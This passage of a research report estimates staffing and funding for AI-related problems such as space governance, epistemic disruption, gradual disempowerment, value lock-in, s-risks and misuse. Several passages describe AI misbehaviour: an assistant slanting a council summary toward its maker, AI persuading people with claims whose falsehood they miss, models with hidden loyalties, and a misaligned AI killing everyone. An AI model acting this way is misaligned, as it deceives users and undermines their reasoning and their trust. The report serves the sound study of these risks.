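FTX collapsed that November. According to a later forum post by someone in the community, FTX had funded the Space Futures Initiative, and many of the people interested in space governance moved to AI safety or to preventing extreme suffering. The author thought the loss of FTX's money contributed to the decline. Interest in AI probably mattered too, since several of these people already believed AI would decide what happened in space.

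Some work continued. Both founders of the Center for Space Governance wrote *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* with three others (Richards, Cernev and colleagues, 2023). In September 2024 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies, held a two-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. The talks included Vollmer's *Post AGI Space Governance* (2024), and Miller (2024) wrote up the workshop in *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024*.

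Forethought, where MacAskill works, is now probably the main centre for work on space governance. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an overview of his priorities, lists "deep space governance" as one of six areas, and 80,000 Hours includes space governance among its "emerging priorities". In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that countries could agree not to claim large amounts of off-world resources, with the agreement taking effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the Solar System or claimed anything there. He suggests that such laws should expire unless governments renew them, because nobody yet knows how people should use space.

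A current narrow count has to rely on these few groups. One of the twelve papers at the top of Forethought's list is about space, which suggests roughly a twelfth of its planned 2026 staff works on it. The low estimate below assumes the two groups founded in 2022 are no longer active, and the high estimate assumes all five of their leaders still work on space full time.

| Group | Low, FTE | High, FTE |
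| --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Center for Space Governance | 0 | 2 |
| Space Futures Initiative | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1.1 | 6.3 |

The true figure is probably near the low end, because Kaleagasi had other commitments and many of the others interested in the field have left. The low end also matches Moorhouse's guess of one FTE. However, the estimate for AI-enabled concentration of power already includes some of this time, because it counted the same paper on space.

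### The grants

No funder appears to have announced a programme for long-term space governance since FTX collapsed. There is no reliable total for yearly spending, but it can be approximated from staff costs. The low staffing estimate implies about $110,000 a year at $100,000 per FTE, and the high estimate implies about $2 million at Forethought's average cost of $317,000. 80,000 Hours' default minimum of $1 million falls within this range.

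Universities and foundations fund ordinary space governance, sometimes in very small amounts. Arizona State University's *Timiebi Aganaba awarded Principled Innovation Research and Teaching Grant* (2026) announced $4,200 for a workshop on how trust and governance in space hold up as technology grows. Finding all such grants would take a long search through university accounts, and the total would be a poor measure of interest in AGI.

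A play-money prediction market gives a rough idea of how much funding people expect. *Will space governance / space colonization get $10m+ from EA funders before 2030?* put the chance at 13%. The question covers public grants from October 2023 to January 2030, so reaching $10 million would take an average of $1.6 million a year, enough for about five people at Forethought's costs. It also counts space colonisation projects, which makes the target easier to reach, but excludes money from people such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The traders therefore expect effective altruist funders to give fairly little.

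The traders' forecast deserves only modest weight. The market is small, with no real money at stake, and the traders may not have considered how fast philanthropy is growing. The target is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 alone. Reaching it will depend mostly on whether a grant-maker takes an interest in space.

### What space lawyers work on

The 400 to 500 people in the broad count belong in the comparison only if their work would help with the problem MacAskill describes. For ownership of resources, some of it clearly would. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't make clear whether a company may keep what it mines. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls such resources the "common heritage of mankind", but no major spacefaring country has ratified it. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates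 have since passed laws that allow companies to own what they extract. A working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is discussing the subject, but progress is slow.

Established scholars also argue about the foundations of space governance. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, contend that fewer countries now accept the idea of space as a commons, which makes it less useful for building new rules. Both work at the Secure World Foundation, one of the think tanks on 80,000 Hours' list. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, consider the treaty deeply aspirational but weak. The Cambridge paper *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares space companies with the East India Companies, using data on how few firms control launches. It shows how such firms can gain market power, exploit unclear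 law and blur the line between public and private authority. This is quite close to the fear that one company will take most of the Solar System, although the paper's argument does not assume an intelligence explosion.

Rules made for small mines in space could later apply to very large ones. Suppose a court decides that a company owns a few tonnes of ice from a lunar crater because it dug them up. Years later, another company surrounds the Sun with solar panels and claims most of the Solar System's energy on the same grounds. The first decision would support that claim, even though the judge was thinking about a small amount of ice. Getting space lawyers to consider the second case while they work on the first could therefore be very useful, and MacAskill proposes doing this.

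Settlement gets less attention, most of it focused on nearby places. The Artemis Accords allow for safety zones around landing sites on the Moon, which some people regard as a first step towards claiming territory. Professor Deplano at the University of Leicester studies space law together with architecture. *Space AI* (2025) notes that Earth orbit already has some rules, while other planets and deep space may need new agreements, and raises the question of which laws would apply to an AI operating on the Moon.

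Self-replicating probes seem to get almost no attention from the established field. Moorhouse suggests requiring uncrewed missions to respond to messages from Earth, so that people could still change a settlement's course after launch. He calls the idea speculative, and it doesn't appear to have become a subject of debate among space lawyers, who spend much of their time on more immediate concerns. Recent items in Brookings' *Space exploration*, for example, cover the US Space Force, investment in space infrastructure, the duty to show "due regard" for other users of space, and data centres in orbit. *Space Citizen* is by Steer, the founder of the Australian Centre for Space Governance and a specialist in space security and the law of armed conflict. Preventing a war in orbit would be very valuable, but it is a different problem from deciding who owns other star systems.

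The right count therefore depends on the question. For probes and other star systems, the narrow estimate of one to six FTEs fits best. For resources in the Solar System, the count should also include lawyers who work on property and mining, of whom there are 40 to 50 if they make up a tenth of the broad count, which is a guess. The full 450 would be fair only for space governance as a whole. The choice greatly affects the comparison with alignment, whose 575 FTEs are 575 times the smallest figure but about 1.3 times the largest. 80,000 Hours considers many parts of space governance "significantly less neglected" than the other problems it prioritises.

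### Whether the topic is overrated

One practitioner, who expected to give out commercial research grants that might touch on space governance, thinks effective altruists overrate the subject. In a forum discussion, he called it a potentially interesting and rewarding career, but not one of the ten best ways for a talented person to improve lives. He thought the main obstacle was getting countries to coordinate and enforce rules. Everyone in the space sector already knows that testing weapons on satellites is a terrible idea, but the great powers have done it anyway. He also expected engineers to do more about space debris than policy papers could, since regulators already know about the danger.

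By contrast, someone who had worked on space policy at a think tank was surprised at how few organisations took the subject seriously, and especially at how few of them had the connections to influence policy. But he too doubted that formal treaties would work, partly because a system for clearing debris could also be used as a weapon against satellites.

The practitioner's examples all concern problems that officials already understand, so they don't settle the question for distant resources. MacAskill thinks governments ignore rapid expansion into space because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If he is right, a few people explaining the argument could make a difference. Moorhouse adds that countries might find it easier to agree about other stars than about satellites, since they lose little today by giving up a claim that matters only in the distant future. He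 isn't sure that this holds in practice. It would be least true once a country had the technology to reach other stars, which is a reason to seek agreement early.

The more serious objection may be that very powerful AI could undo earlier agreements about space or produce better ones. Such AI arrives first in nearly all the futures in which space matters most this century. Moorhouse has accepted much of this. In reply to a reader, he said he was significantly less excited about long-term space governance than about alignment and AI governance, though he put the chance that early work would survive the arrival of such AI at a little above zero. That supports having a handful of people who can talk to space lawyers and suggest clauses for new laws, but it is a weak case for a field of hundreds, however neglected the subject looks on the narrow count.

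## Epistemic disruption: damage to public knowledge and reasoning

Epistemic disruption refers to the ways very advanced AI could change how people reason, individually and collectively. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both good and bad effects. AI could talk people into falsehoods, but it could also check facts, forecast events and give better advice than human experts.

They list four kinds of damage. AI might argue so well for false claims that many people believe them. People might react by distrusting every argument, including sound ones. AI might search for ideas that spread well whether or not they are true, as beliefs about witches once did. Governments might ignore important discoveries out of habit or self-interest. Alignment wouldn't prevent any of this, since an aligned AI system can still do what a propagandist asks.

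Counting researchers and funding requires dividing the field differently, by who does the work. Some researchers measure how well AI persuades and manipulates people. Other concerns are AI advisers that quietly favour someone and events that move too fast for people to follow. A few groups build AI tools to improve judgement and forecasting.

### Persuasion

Some of the best evidence on persuasion comes from a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute. It funded *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and five of the paper's eight authors work there. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

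In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by giving information and offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

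| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group, points | AI's lead over them, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid for about eight hours of research. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The debaters matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken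 about a minute and a half.

This suggests that AI wins mostly by supplying more material. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

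That last result weakens one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for optimism. They assume users will prefer honest, truthful models and that competition will therefore push companies to build them. Customers can only reward honesty if they can recognise it, and most of these participants couldn't. Companies may still lose customers over errors that users discover later, such as a wrong train time, but few people ever find out whether a statistic about immigration was correct.

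The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After a chat with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

But the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. To change an election this way, a political campaign would have to get strangers to argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes, probably many times.

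Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies by several other teams on how AI changes voting preferences, purchases and belief in conspiracy theories, some of them published in *Nature* and *Science*. A narrow count that excluded these teams because they study present-day chatbots would miss most of the evidence on the subject.

### Biased advisers and fast events

People who would never argue politics with an unknown chatbot may still ask an AI assistant for advice every day. Suppose a town council uses an assistant to summarise 4,000 letters about a proposed data centre that the assistant's maker plans to rent. The summary has three paragraphs on jobs and one line on noise. Every sentence is true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and the councillors would have to read the letters themselves to notice the slant.

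Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry. If both sides in a dispute have equally good AI, the companies that supply it can still tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Equal access for users wouldn't help. (This is also a route to concentrated power, so some of the people looking for hidden loyalties in AI are already in that count.)

Small grants pay for some work on the problem. The Cosmos Institute funds AI prototypes, and its latest and largest round includes 33 projects on truth-seeking, according to its *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*. Judging by their one-line descriptions, four of these look for slant in what AI tells people: a public record of how models treat lawful but contested speech, a record of how AI answers change over time, a chatbot that audits its own bias, and a study of how hints about the user affect the facts a model mentions.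 The institute's *Cosmos Grants* puts typical awards at $1,000 to $10,000, so funding for the four would usually total $40,000 at most.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of events moving too fast by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. During an intelligence explosion, officials might get plenty of accurate advice from AI but have no time to work out which advice to believe.

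None of the 33 truth-seeking projects is mainly about this, which fits Hadshar's impression that few people have studied it. The closest work is on forecasting, which could give officials a little more warning.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours does not separately estimate how many people work on epistemic disruption. The closest thing is *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, September 2025), its profile of constructive uses of AI. It covers tools that help people understand the world, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasters, and tools that help groups cooperate, such as AI negotiators and systems for checking that countries keep to an agreement. Qureshi writes that "only a handful of projects" are building such tools, which she calls a drop in the ocean beside the billions going into general AI agents.

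This is an impression of the number of projects. She doesn't say how many people work on them. The other number in the profile, a few hundred, is how many more people she would like to see in the area. 80,000 Hours' more general page, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. It says the number for many other AI risks is "in the tens", but doesn't give a figure for each problem.

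Qureshi also considers the objection that companies may build these tools anyway, because people will pay for them. Banks will pay for good forecasts, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already sell research assistants that gather and summarise evidence. Counting the developers of these commercial products would make the field far larger than a handful of projects. Qureshi partly accepts the objection, but replies that even a few months' head start could matter, and that there is little commercial demand for some of the tools, such as those for reasoning about ethics or forecasting things that nobody trades. Her case is therefore strongest for the unprofitable tools, and a narrow count should concentrate on those.

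### A narrow count

The largest dedicated programme is Coefficient Giving's call for work on AI that forecasts events and reasons soundly. The funder planned to award $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* sets project lengths at six months to two years, and applications were open until at least 30 January 2026. The low estimate below spreads $8 million over two years and divides the yearly amount by Forethought's average cost of $317,000 per FTE. The high estimate assumes that grantees spend $10 million in one year at $150,000 per FTE, the top of Longview's fellowship range.

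The Cosmos Institute's grants look much bigger in a head count than in FTEs. Its truth-seeking programme began in May 2025 as a partnership with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, worth $1 million, including computing credits (FIRE 2025). Cosmos chose 27 people in the first round (Cosmos Institute, *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*) and 24 in the second, including some working on other subjects (Cosmos Institute, *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*). Each project lasts 90 days, and few people could live on a $10,000 grant for that long. The low estimate assumes that each of the 33 truth-seeking projects in the latest round takes one person one day a week. The high estimate includes all 80 projects in the round, because many of the others try to stop people deferring too much to AI, and assumes one full-time person on each.

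The Future of Life Foundation, which is separate from the Future of Life Institute, ran the 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in 2025 for people starting work on such tools. It offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000. The estimates are based on 10 and 30 fellows, each counted as a little under a quarter of an FTE.

Qureshi drew much of her profile from an article by Forethought, which has since written about ideas such as scenario planning on demand, which would let people explore the likely results of a decision before making it. The count includes one to four FTEs at Forethought, the same range as for concentration of power. The last row covers five more projects, which is one reading of "a handful", with one to three people each. They include the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that works on AI for public deliberation. The cost per person is $100,000 in the low estimate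 and $317,000 in the high one.

| Group or programme | Low, FTE | High, FTE | Low, per year | High, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving's call | 13 | 67 | $4M | $10M |
| Cosmos Institute, latest round | 2 | 20 | under $0.1M | $0.8M |
| Future of Life Foundation fellows | 2 | 7 | $0.3M | $1.5M |
| Forethought | 1 | 4 | $0.3M | $1.3M |
| AI Objectives Institute and four other projects | 5 | 15 | $0.5M | $4.8M |
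| Total | 23 | 113 | about $5M | about $18M |

More than half of each FTE total comes from Coefficient Giving's call and is based on what the foundation planned to award. Without the call, the range would be 10 to 46 FTEs. Coefficient Giving also expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with global catastrophic risks, so a strict count would include only part of the money. Some FTEs may also be counted twice, since any of the other groups could have applied to the call.

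Alignment's 575 FTEs are 5 to 25 times the total for epistemic disruption, and its funding, $235 million by the low estimate, is about 13 to 46 times as much. The gap in people is narrower than for digital minds or concentration of power, mainly because one funder decided to back forecasting tools. Counting persuasion researchers would narrow it further. If six teams of eight people spent half their time on AI persuasion, they would add 24 FTEs, about as many as the low estimate of FTEs for epistemic disruption.

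### Misinformation and media research

The established field is much larger. It includes psychologists who study why people believe rumours, political scientists who test campaign adverts, fact-checkers, and scholars of journalism and propaganda. A total for all of them is hard to find, partly because they work in many university departments and their grants rarely share a label.

One recent pledge gives some idea of how much money is available for related work. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Humanity AI, the group of foundations discussed under concentration of power, pledged its $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Cummings (2026) lists the group's concerns as democracy, labour, journalism and education. If the money were split evenly among these four and the shares for democracy and journalism were counted here, they would come to $50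 million a year, roughly three to ten times the narrow total.

Both steps in that calculation make the estimate too high. More than half of the first $18.1 million was still set aside for an open call in May 2026, and much work on AI and democracy has little to do with how people reason. One of the clearer examples of work that does is a project on AI and civic education, led by the research institute Data & Society with a $3 million grant. On the other hand, the pledge excludes university salaries, government research grants and the budgets of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, which together probably come to far more.

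In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech, and it cancelled existing grants. Any broad count of funding made before then would overstate what remains in the United States.

How much the older field should count depends on the part of the problem, and for persuasion it should count for a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues could recruit canvassers as serious opponents because earlier field experiments had shown that canvassers can have lasting effects on political attitudes. The same literature shows that the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, which is the main reason for calm. A researcher who has spent ten years measuring the effect of television adverts can start on chatbots within months.

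Fact-checking transfers less well. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many people neither use nor trust fact-checking organisations, and often keep their political views after a correction. They are more hopeful about AI. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A professional fact-checker could help build such a system and test its accuracy, but would need to work with engineers.

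The older field offers much less help with slanted advice and with events that move too fast for observers to follow. Most of its methods depend on finding a false claim or a message that many people have seen. The council's summary of its letters contains no false claim, and only the councillors read it. Testing for that kind of slant means putting the same question to a model thousands of times with small changes, and it requires a standard for what a fair summary would have said. Four grants of up to $10,000 are a very small start on this work.

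Epistemic disruption as a whole is not clearly more neglected than alignment, and on a broad count it may well be less neglected. Biased advisers and the speed of events do seem more neglected than alignment, since probably only a small number of people have done dedicated work on them so far. The case for neglect is weakest for persuasion, where a government institute is already paying for preregistered experiments with thousands of participants.

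## Gradual disempowerment, value lock-in, extreme suffering and AI misuse

The last four problems are gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without a takeover; value lock-in, in which values or institutions become permanently fixed; risks of extreme suffering on a vast scale, which researchers call suffering risks or s-risks; and AI misuse, such as using AI to engineer a pandemic.

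Few estimates have been published for gradual disempowerment, value lock-in or extreme suffering. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI, but it doesn't divide them among the risks. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, has written that it commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record), but they were unpublished at the time. The remaining evidence is 80,000 Hours' profiles of individual problems and the number of staff at a few small groups.

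### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the main argument. Economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and voters. That dependence weakens as AI replaces human work and thinking.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI deceiving anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical company board that rejects its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The board will probably follow the advice next time. Each such decision makes sense to the people making it, and competitors have to copy it. Companies run this way can then use their wealth to influence governments, so a loss of control in one area spreads to others.

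80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how many people work on the problem, but it names four organisations where someone might do relevant research: Forethought, Coefficient Giving, Rethink Priorities and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the 2025 paper. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five FTEs at ACS. The low estimate here is half of that, 2.5 FTEs. The high estimate is 15 FTEs: all five at ACS, four at Forethought, one each at Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities, and one for each of the paper's four authors based elsewhere. Alignment has 38 to 230 times as many FTEs.

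There are far more economists who study automation, although nobody seems to have published a count. They study which jobs machines take over, what happens to wages, and how much of a country's income goes to workers. Some of this work would help directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI, which economists know how to design, and measures of how much influence people and AI each have in the economy. If 300 economists spent a tenth of their time on such questions (both numbers are guesses), they would add 30 FTEs, twice the high estimate.

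Other questions fall outside what most of these economists study. Suppose AI does nearly all the work in some country, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen a good income. An economist measuring living standards would find most people better off. But the government would no longer need their labour or their taxes, and if it halved the payments ten years later, a strike would stop almost nothing. Wage data can't show whether citizens could still make the government reverse the cut. Political scientists who study states funded by oil probably come closer to answering that. Economics offers even less on culture. Media companies might use AI to make ever more addictive content, which would change what people want, and economists usually take people's wants as given.

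The low count may partly reflect how little anyone knows about solutions. 80,000 Hours is unsure which interventions would work and mostly recommends more research. It also lists the possible lack of good solutions as a reason to doubt that the problem is pressing. A few dozen researchers could find out whether good solutions exist, but it would be hard to give a thousand people useful work yet.

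### Value lock-in

The clearest example of lock-in is a dictatorship that never ends. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare, gives three reasons why past totalitarian regimes fell: foreign armies defeated them, people at home resisted, or a leader died and the successors changed course. AI could make all three less likely. A dictator could order an AI system to pursue his goals after his death, with error correction to keep those goals from drifting.

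80,000 Hours doesn't know of anyone who works directly on the risk of lasting totalitarianism. It estimates that think tanks and research institutes protecting democracy, such as V-Dem and Freedom House, spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on related work. It also considers counting part of NATO's military spending, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since other countries have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. A thousandth of that would be about $1.2 billion, more than the high total for alignment. But 80,000 Hours thinks hardly any of these institutions are considering the worst case, in which a technological breakthrough lets one regime conquer much of the world and stay in power.

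The broad effort matters even for someone who prefers the narrow count. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses to estimate the risk over roughly the next century:

25% (AI makes entrenchment possible) × 25% (someone tries) × 5% (they succeed) = about 0.3%

The 5% risk estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world, including armies, courts and democratic institutions, to do a lot to resist. Anyone who calls the problem neglected because nobody works on it should therefore either use a higher risk estimate or count that resistance as part of the effort.

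Some work on AI risk could also make lock-in more likely. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of catastrophes will lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian movement could later take over. A global system for monitoring AI may reduce the risk of catastrophe but raise the risk of lock-in, and counting the researchers who work on it can't show which effect is larger.

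Stable totalitarianism is also narrower than value lock-in, because a democracy could lock in a mistaken value too. The only organisation McAleese lists under lock-in is Formation Research, with two FTEs. Its founder, Alfie Lamerton, writes in *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* that he chose lock-in because it "seemed highly neglected". He spent eight weeks developing the idea with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. The Manifund funding request *Minimising Lock-In Risk* records £4,000 from BlueDot in September 2024 and a plan for Lamerton to direct the project for a year without expanding the team.

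Alfie Lamerton has since narrowed the subject. In a post on why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties, he writes that the project began as an attempt to set up an organisation on lock-in risks and has now turned to experiments on AI models with hidden allegiances. He was still hiring a founding team. MATS's page *Alfie Lamerton* describes his work as covering AI-enabled totalitarianism, coups and extreme power concentration. Two FTEs is therefore probably too high for value lock-in, and the count for concentration of power already includes his project. Without it, the number of people in dedicated groups on value lock-in may be zero.

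The founder entered the area because it was empty, then moved to a question he could test with experiments. This suggests that the broad problem of lock-in is hard to turn into a job, though one founder's choice is weak evidence about a whole field.

### Extreme suffering

80,000 Hours' *‘S-risks’* (2022) estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on these risks. It divides them into three types, following the Center for Reducing Suffering. Agential risks come from people or AI systems that cause harm on purpose, for instance to carry out a threat. Incidental risks are side effects of pursuing other goals, like the animal suffering caused by factory farming to produce cheap meat. Natural risks arise without anyone causing them, like the suffering of wild animals.

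How likely extreme suffering is depends on how it's defined. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain more suffering than Earth has seen so far, because there may be many more individuals. It considers outcomes worse than human extinction very unlikely, but adds that the research is so neglected that it's hard to know.

Alignment would only partly help to prevent s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes aligning AI with human intent as neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing them. An aligned AI could still carry out a sadist's orders, while a misaligned one might kill everyone quickly, which would be a catastrophe but not an s-risk unless the AI went on to create minds that suffered.

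*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, lists only two organisations that mainly research s-risks: the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. McAleese lists five FTEs at the first and omits the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a London charity that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it sought $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026, so its whole budget is larger. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

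The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) planned to spend the money on computing, one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator. If it made all these hires and nobody left, it would have eight to ten staff. The low estimate below counts its five current staff and adds one FTE for the Center for Reducing Suffering, while the high estimate counts ten and adds five. The costs per FTE are the same as for concentration of power: $100,000 in the low estimate and $317,000 in the high one.

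| Problem | Low, FTE | High, FTE | Low, per year | High, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2.5 | 15 | $0.3M | $4.8M |
| Value lock-in | 0 | 2 | $0 | $0.6M |
| Extreme suffering | 6 | 15 | $0.6M | $4.8M |

The 80,000 Hours figure of fewer than 50 people is consistent with 15 FTEs if most of the others are students, independent writers or academics who work on the subject part-time.

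Each type of risk has different neighbouring fields. For agential risks, the nearest work is on cooperation between AI systems. McAleese lists 11 FTEs under "multi-agent alignment", already included in the alignment total. For incidental risks, animal advocates have long experience of getting people to care about beings they don't see, and the Sentience Institute, which is counted under digital minds, applies this to AI. Natural risks overlap least with AI research.

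### AI misuse

An AI system that does what its user asks will also help a user who wants to kill people. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025) focuses mainly on new weapons of mass destruction, especially bioweapons deadlier and more contagious than natural diseases, and on cyberattacks that could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Work on biological threats has plenty of funding, depending on what one counts.

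| What the figure covers | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| Preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, worldwide (2024 estimate) | about $130 billion |
| US biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| Work on the worst biological risks, adjusted for quality | about $1 billion |

The first two figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which puts US biodefence at $17 billion in 2019. The third comes from 80,000 Hours' list of the most pressing problems. Gregory Lewis made the last estimate, which also appears in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He weighted spending by how much it helps against the worst risks, and most of the total comes from work with other aims. If a flu-monitoring network costs $10 million and helps a tenth as much per dollar as a project aimed at engineered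 pandemics, it counts as $1 million.

These figures are easy to misread. A commenter on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* noticed that the post seemed to treat $88.2 billion as the US government's yearly biosecurity budget, when it was a five-year funding request. That is about $17.6 billion a year, and Congress doesn't always grant requests. The commenter preferred an estimate of $23 billion for 2023 from the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. Comparisons between problems also depend on which total is used. 80,000 Hours notes that engineered pandemics get 1/500th of the money that climate change does, which implies $500 billion to $1 trillion for climate. That is only four to eight times the $130 billion for all outbreaks.

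Little of this money is described as AI funding, but much of it would help protect against AI misuse. Good masks work equally well against viruses designed by people or by AI. 80,000 Hours recommends elastomeric respirators, reusable masks that typically filter out 99% of particles and cost under $50. Sequencing the genetic material in waste water could also detect a new pathogen, whoever made it. A smaller set of measures is specific to AI: training models not to produce dangerous genetic sequences, limiting access to the data they could learn this from, and improving the screening of DNA orders, which AI can help a buyer evade.

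A large budget can also be too small. Stockpiling respirators for essential workers around the world would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year, which is more than all current spending on preventing engineered pandemics.

Cybersecurity spending is harder to total, and there seems to be no public figure for spending against AI-enabled attacks. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* mentions a £5 billion government investment to set up Britain's National Cyber Force, but that covers cyber operations in general and isn't a yearly figure. The *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation*, a funding call from the British research agency ARIA, is more relevant. Private funding is easier to find. If the OpenAI Foundation split its $130 million in resilience grants evenly among its four areas, biosecurity and cybersecurity would together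 get about $65 million.

A narrow head count for misuse could start with the 21 FTEs that McAleese lists under AI security, at Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI, Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research. The high estimate adds the 50 technical staff he counts at the UK's AI Security Institute and half of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at companies, the half not assigned to alignment. That brings the total to about 260, but many of those people work on other things, such as chatbots' effects on mental health. Neither figure includes anyone in biosecurity.

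Funding for these four problems is too uneven for one statement about how neglected they are. Even on the high estimates, gradual disempowerment, value lock-in and extreme suffering together receive about $10 million a year. Preventing engineered pandemics receives roughly 100 to 200 times as much, which is about four to nine times the low total for alignment. Governments were funding biodefence long before anyone worried about AGI, because outbreaks kill their own citizens, and companies buy security because an attack costs them money immediately. Nobody yet has a comparable reason to pay for research on lock-in or on the suffering of minds that don't exist.

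## How the choice of categories changes the comparison

On the narrow counts, alignment has more people than any of the other eight problems. Its lead ranges from twofold to more than five-hundredfold, and much of that variation comes from how people categorize the work. The table below uses 575 FTEs for alignment throughout, which is the projection for autumn 2026 from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. "No count" means nobody seems to have published a head count.

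| Problem | Narrow count, FTE | Broad count | Money per year | Main source and date | 575 ÷ narrow | 575 ÷ broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical alignment | 575 | 600 to 1,200 in technical AI safety | $235M to $1.1B | McAleese, 2025, projected to 2026 | – | – |
| Digital minds | 20 to 61 | At least 166 people | $2.8M to $12.4M | PRISM's directory and a newsletter, 2026 | 9 to 29 | 3.5 at most |
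| Concentration of power | 6.5 to 35 | No count | $0.7M to $11M | 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 16 to 88 | Unknown |
| Space governance | 1.1 to 6.3 | 400 to 500 people | $0.1M to $2M | Forethought, 2026; 80,000 Hours, probably 2022 | 91 to 520 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Epistemic disruption | 23 to 113 | No count | $5M to $18M | Coefficient Giving and Cosmos Institute, 2025 to 2026 | 5 to 25 | Unknown |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2.5 to 15 | No count | $0.3M to $4.8M | McAleese, 2025 | 38 to 230 | Unknown |
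| Value lock-in | 0 to 2 | No count | $0 to $0.6M | McAleese, 2025 | 290 or more | Unknown |
| Extreme suffering | 6 to 15 | No count | $0.6M to $4.8M | McAleese, 2025 | 38 to 96 | Unknown |
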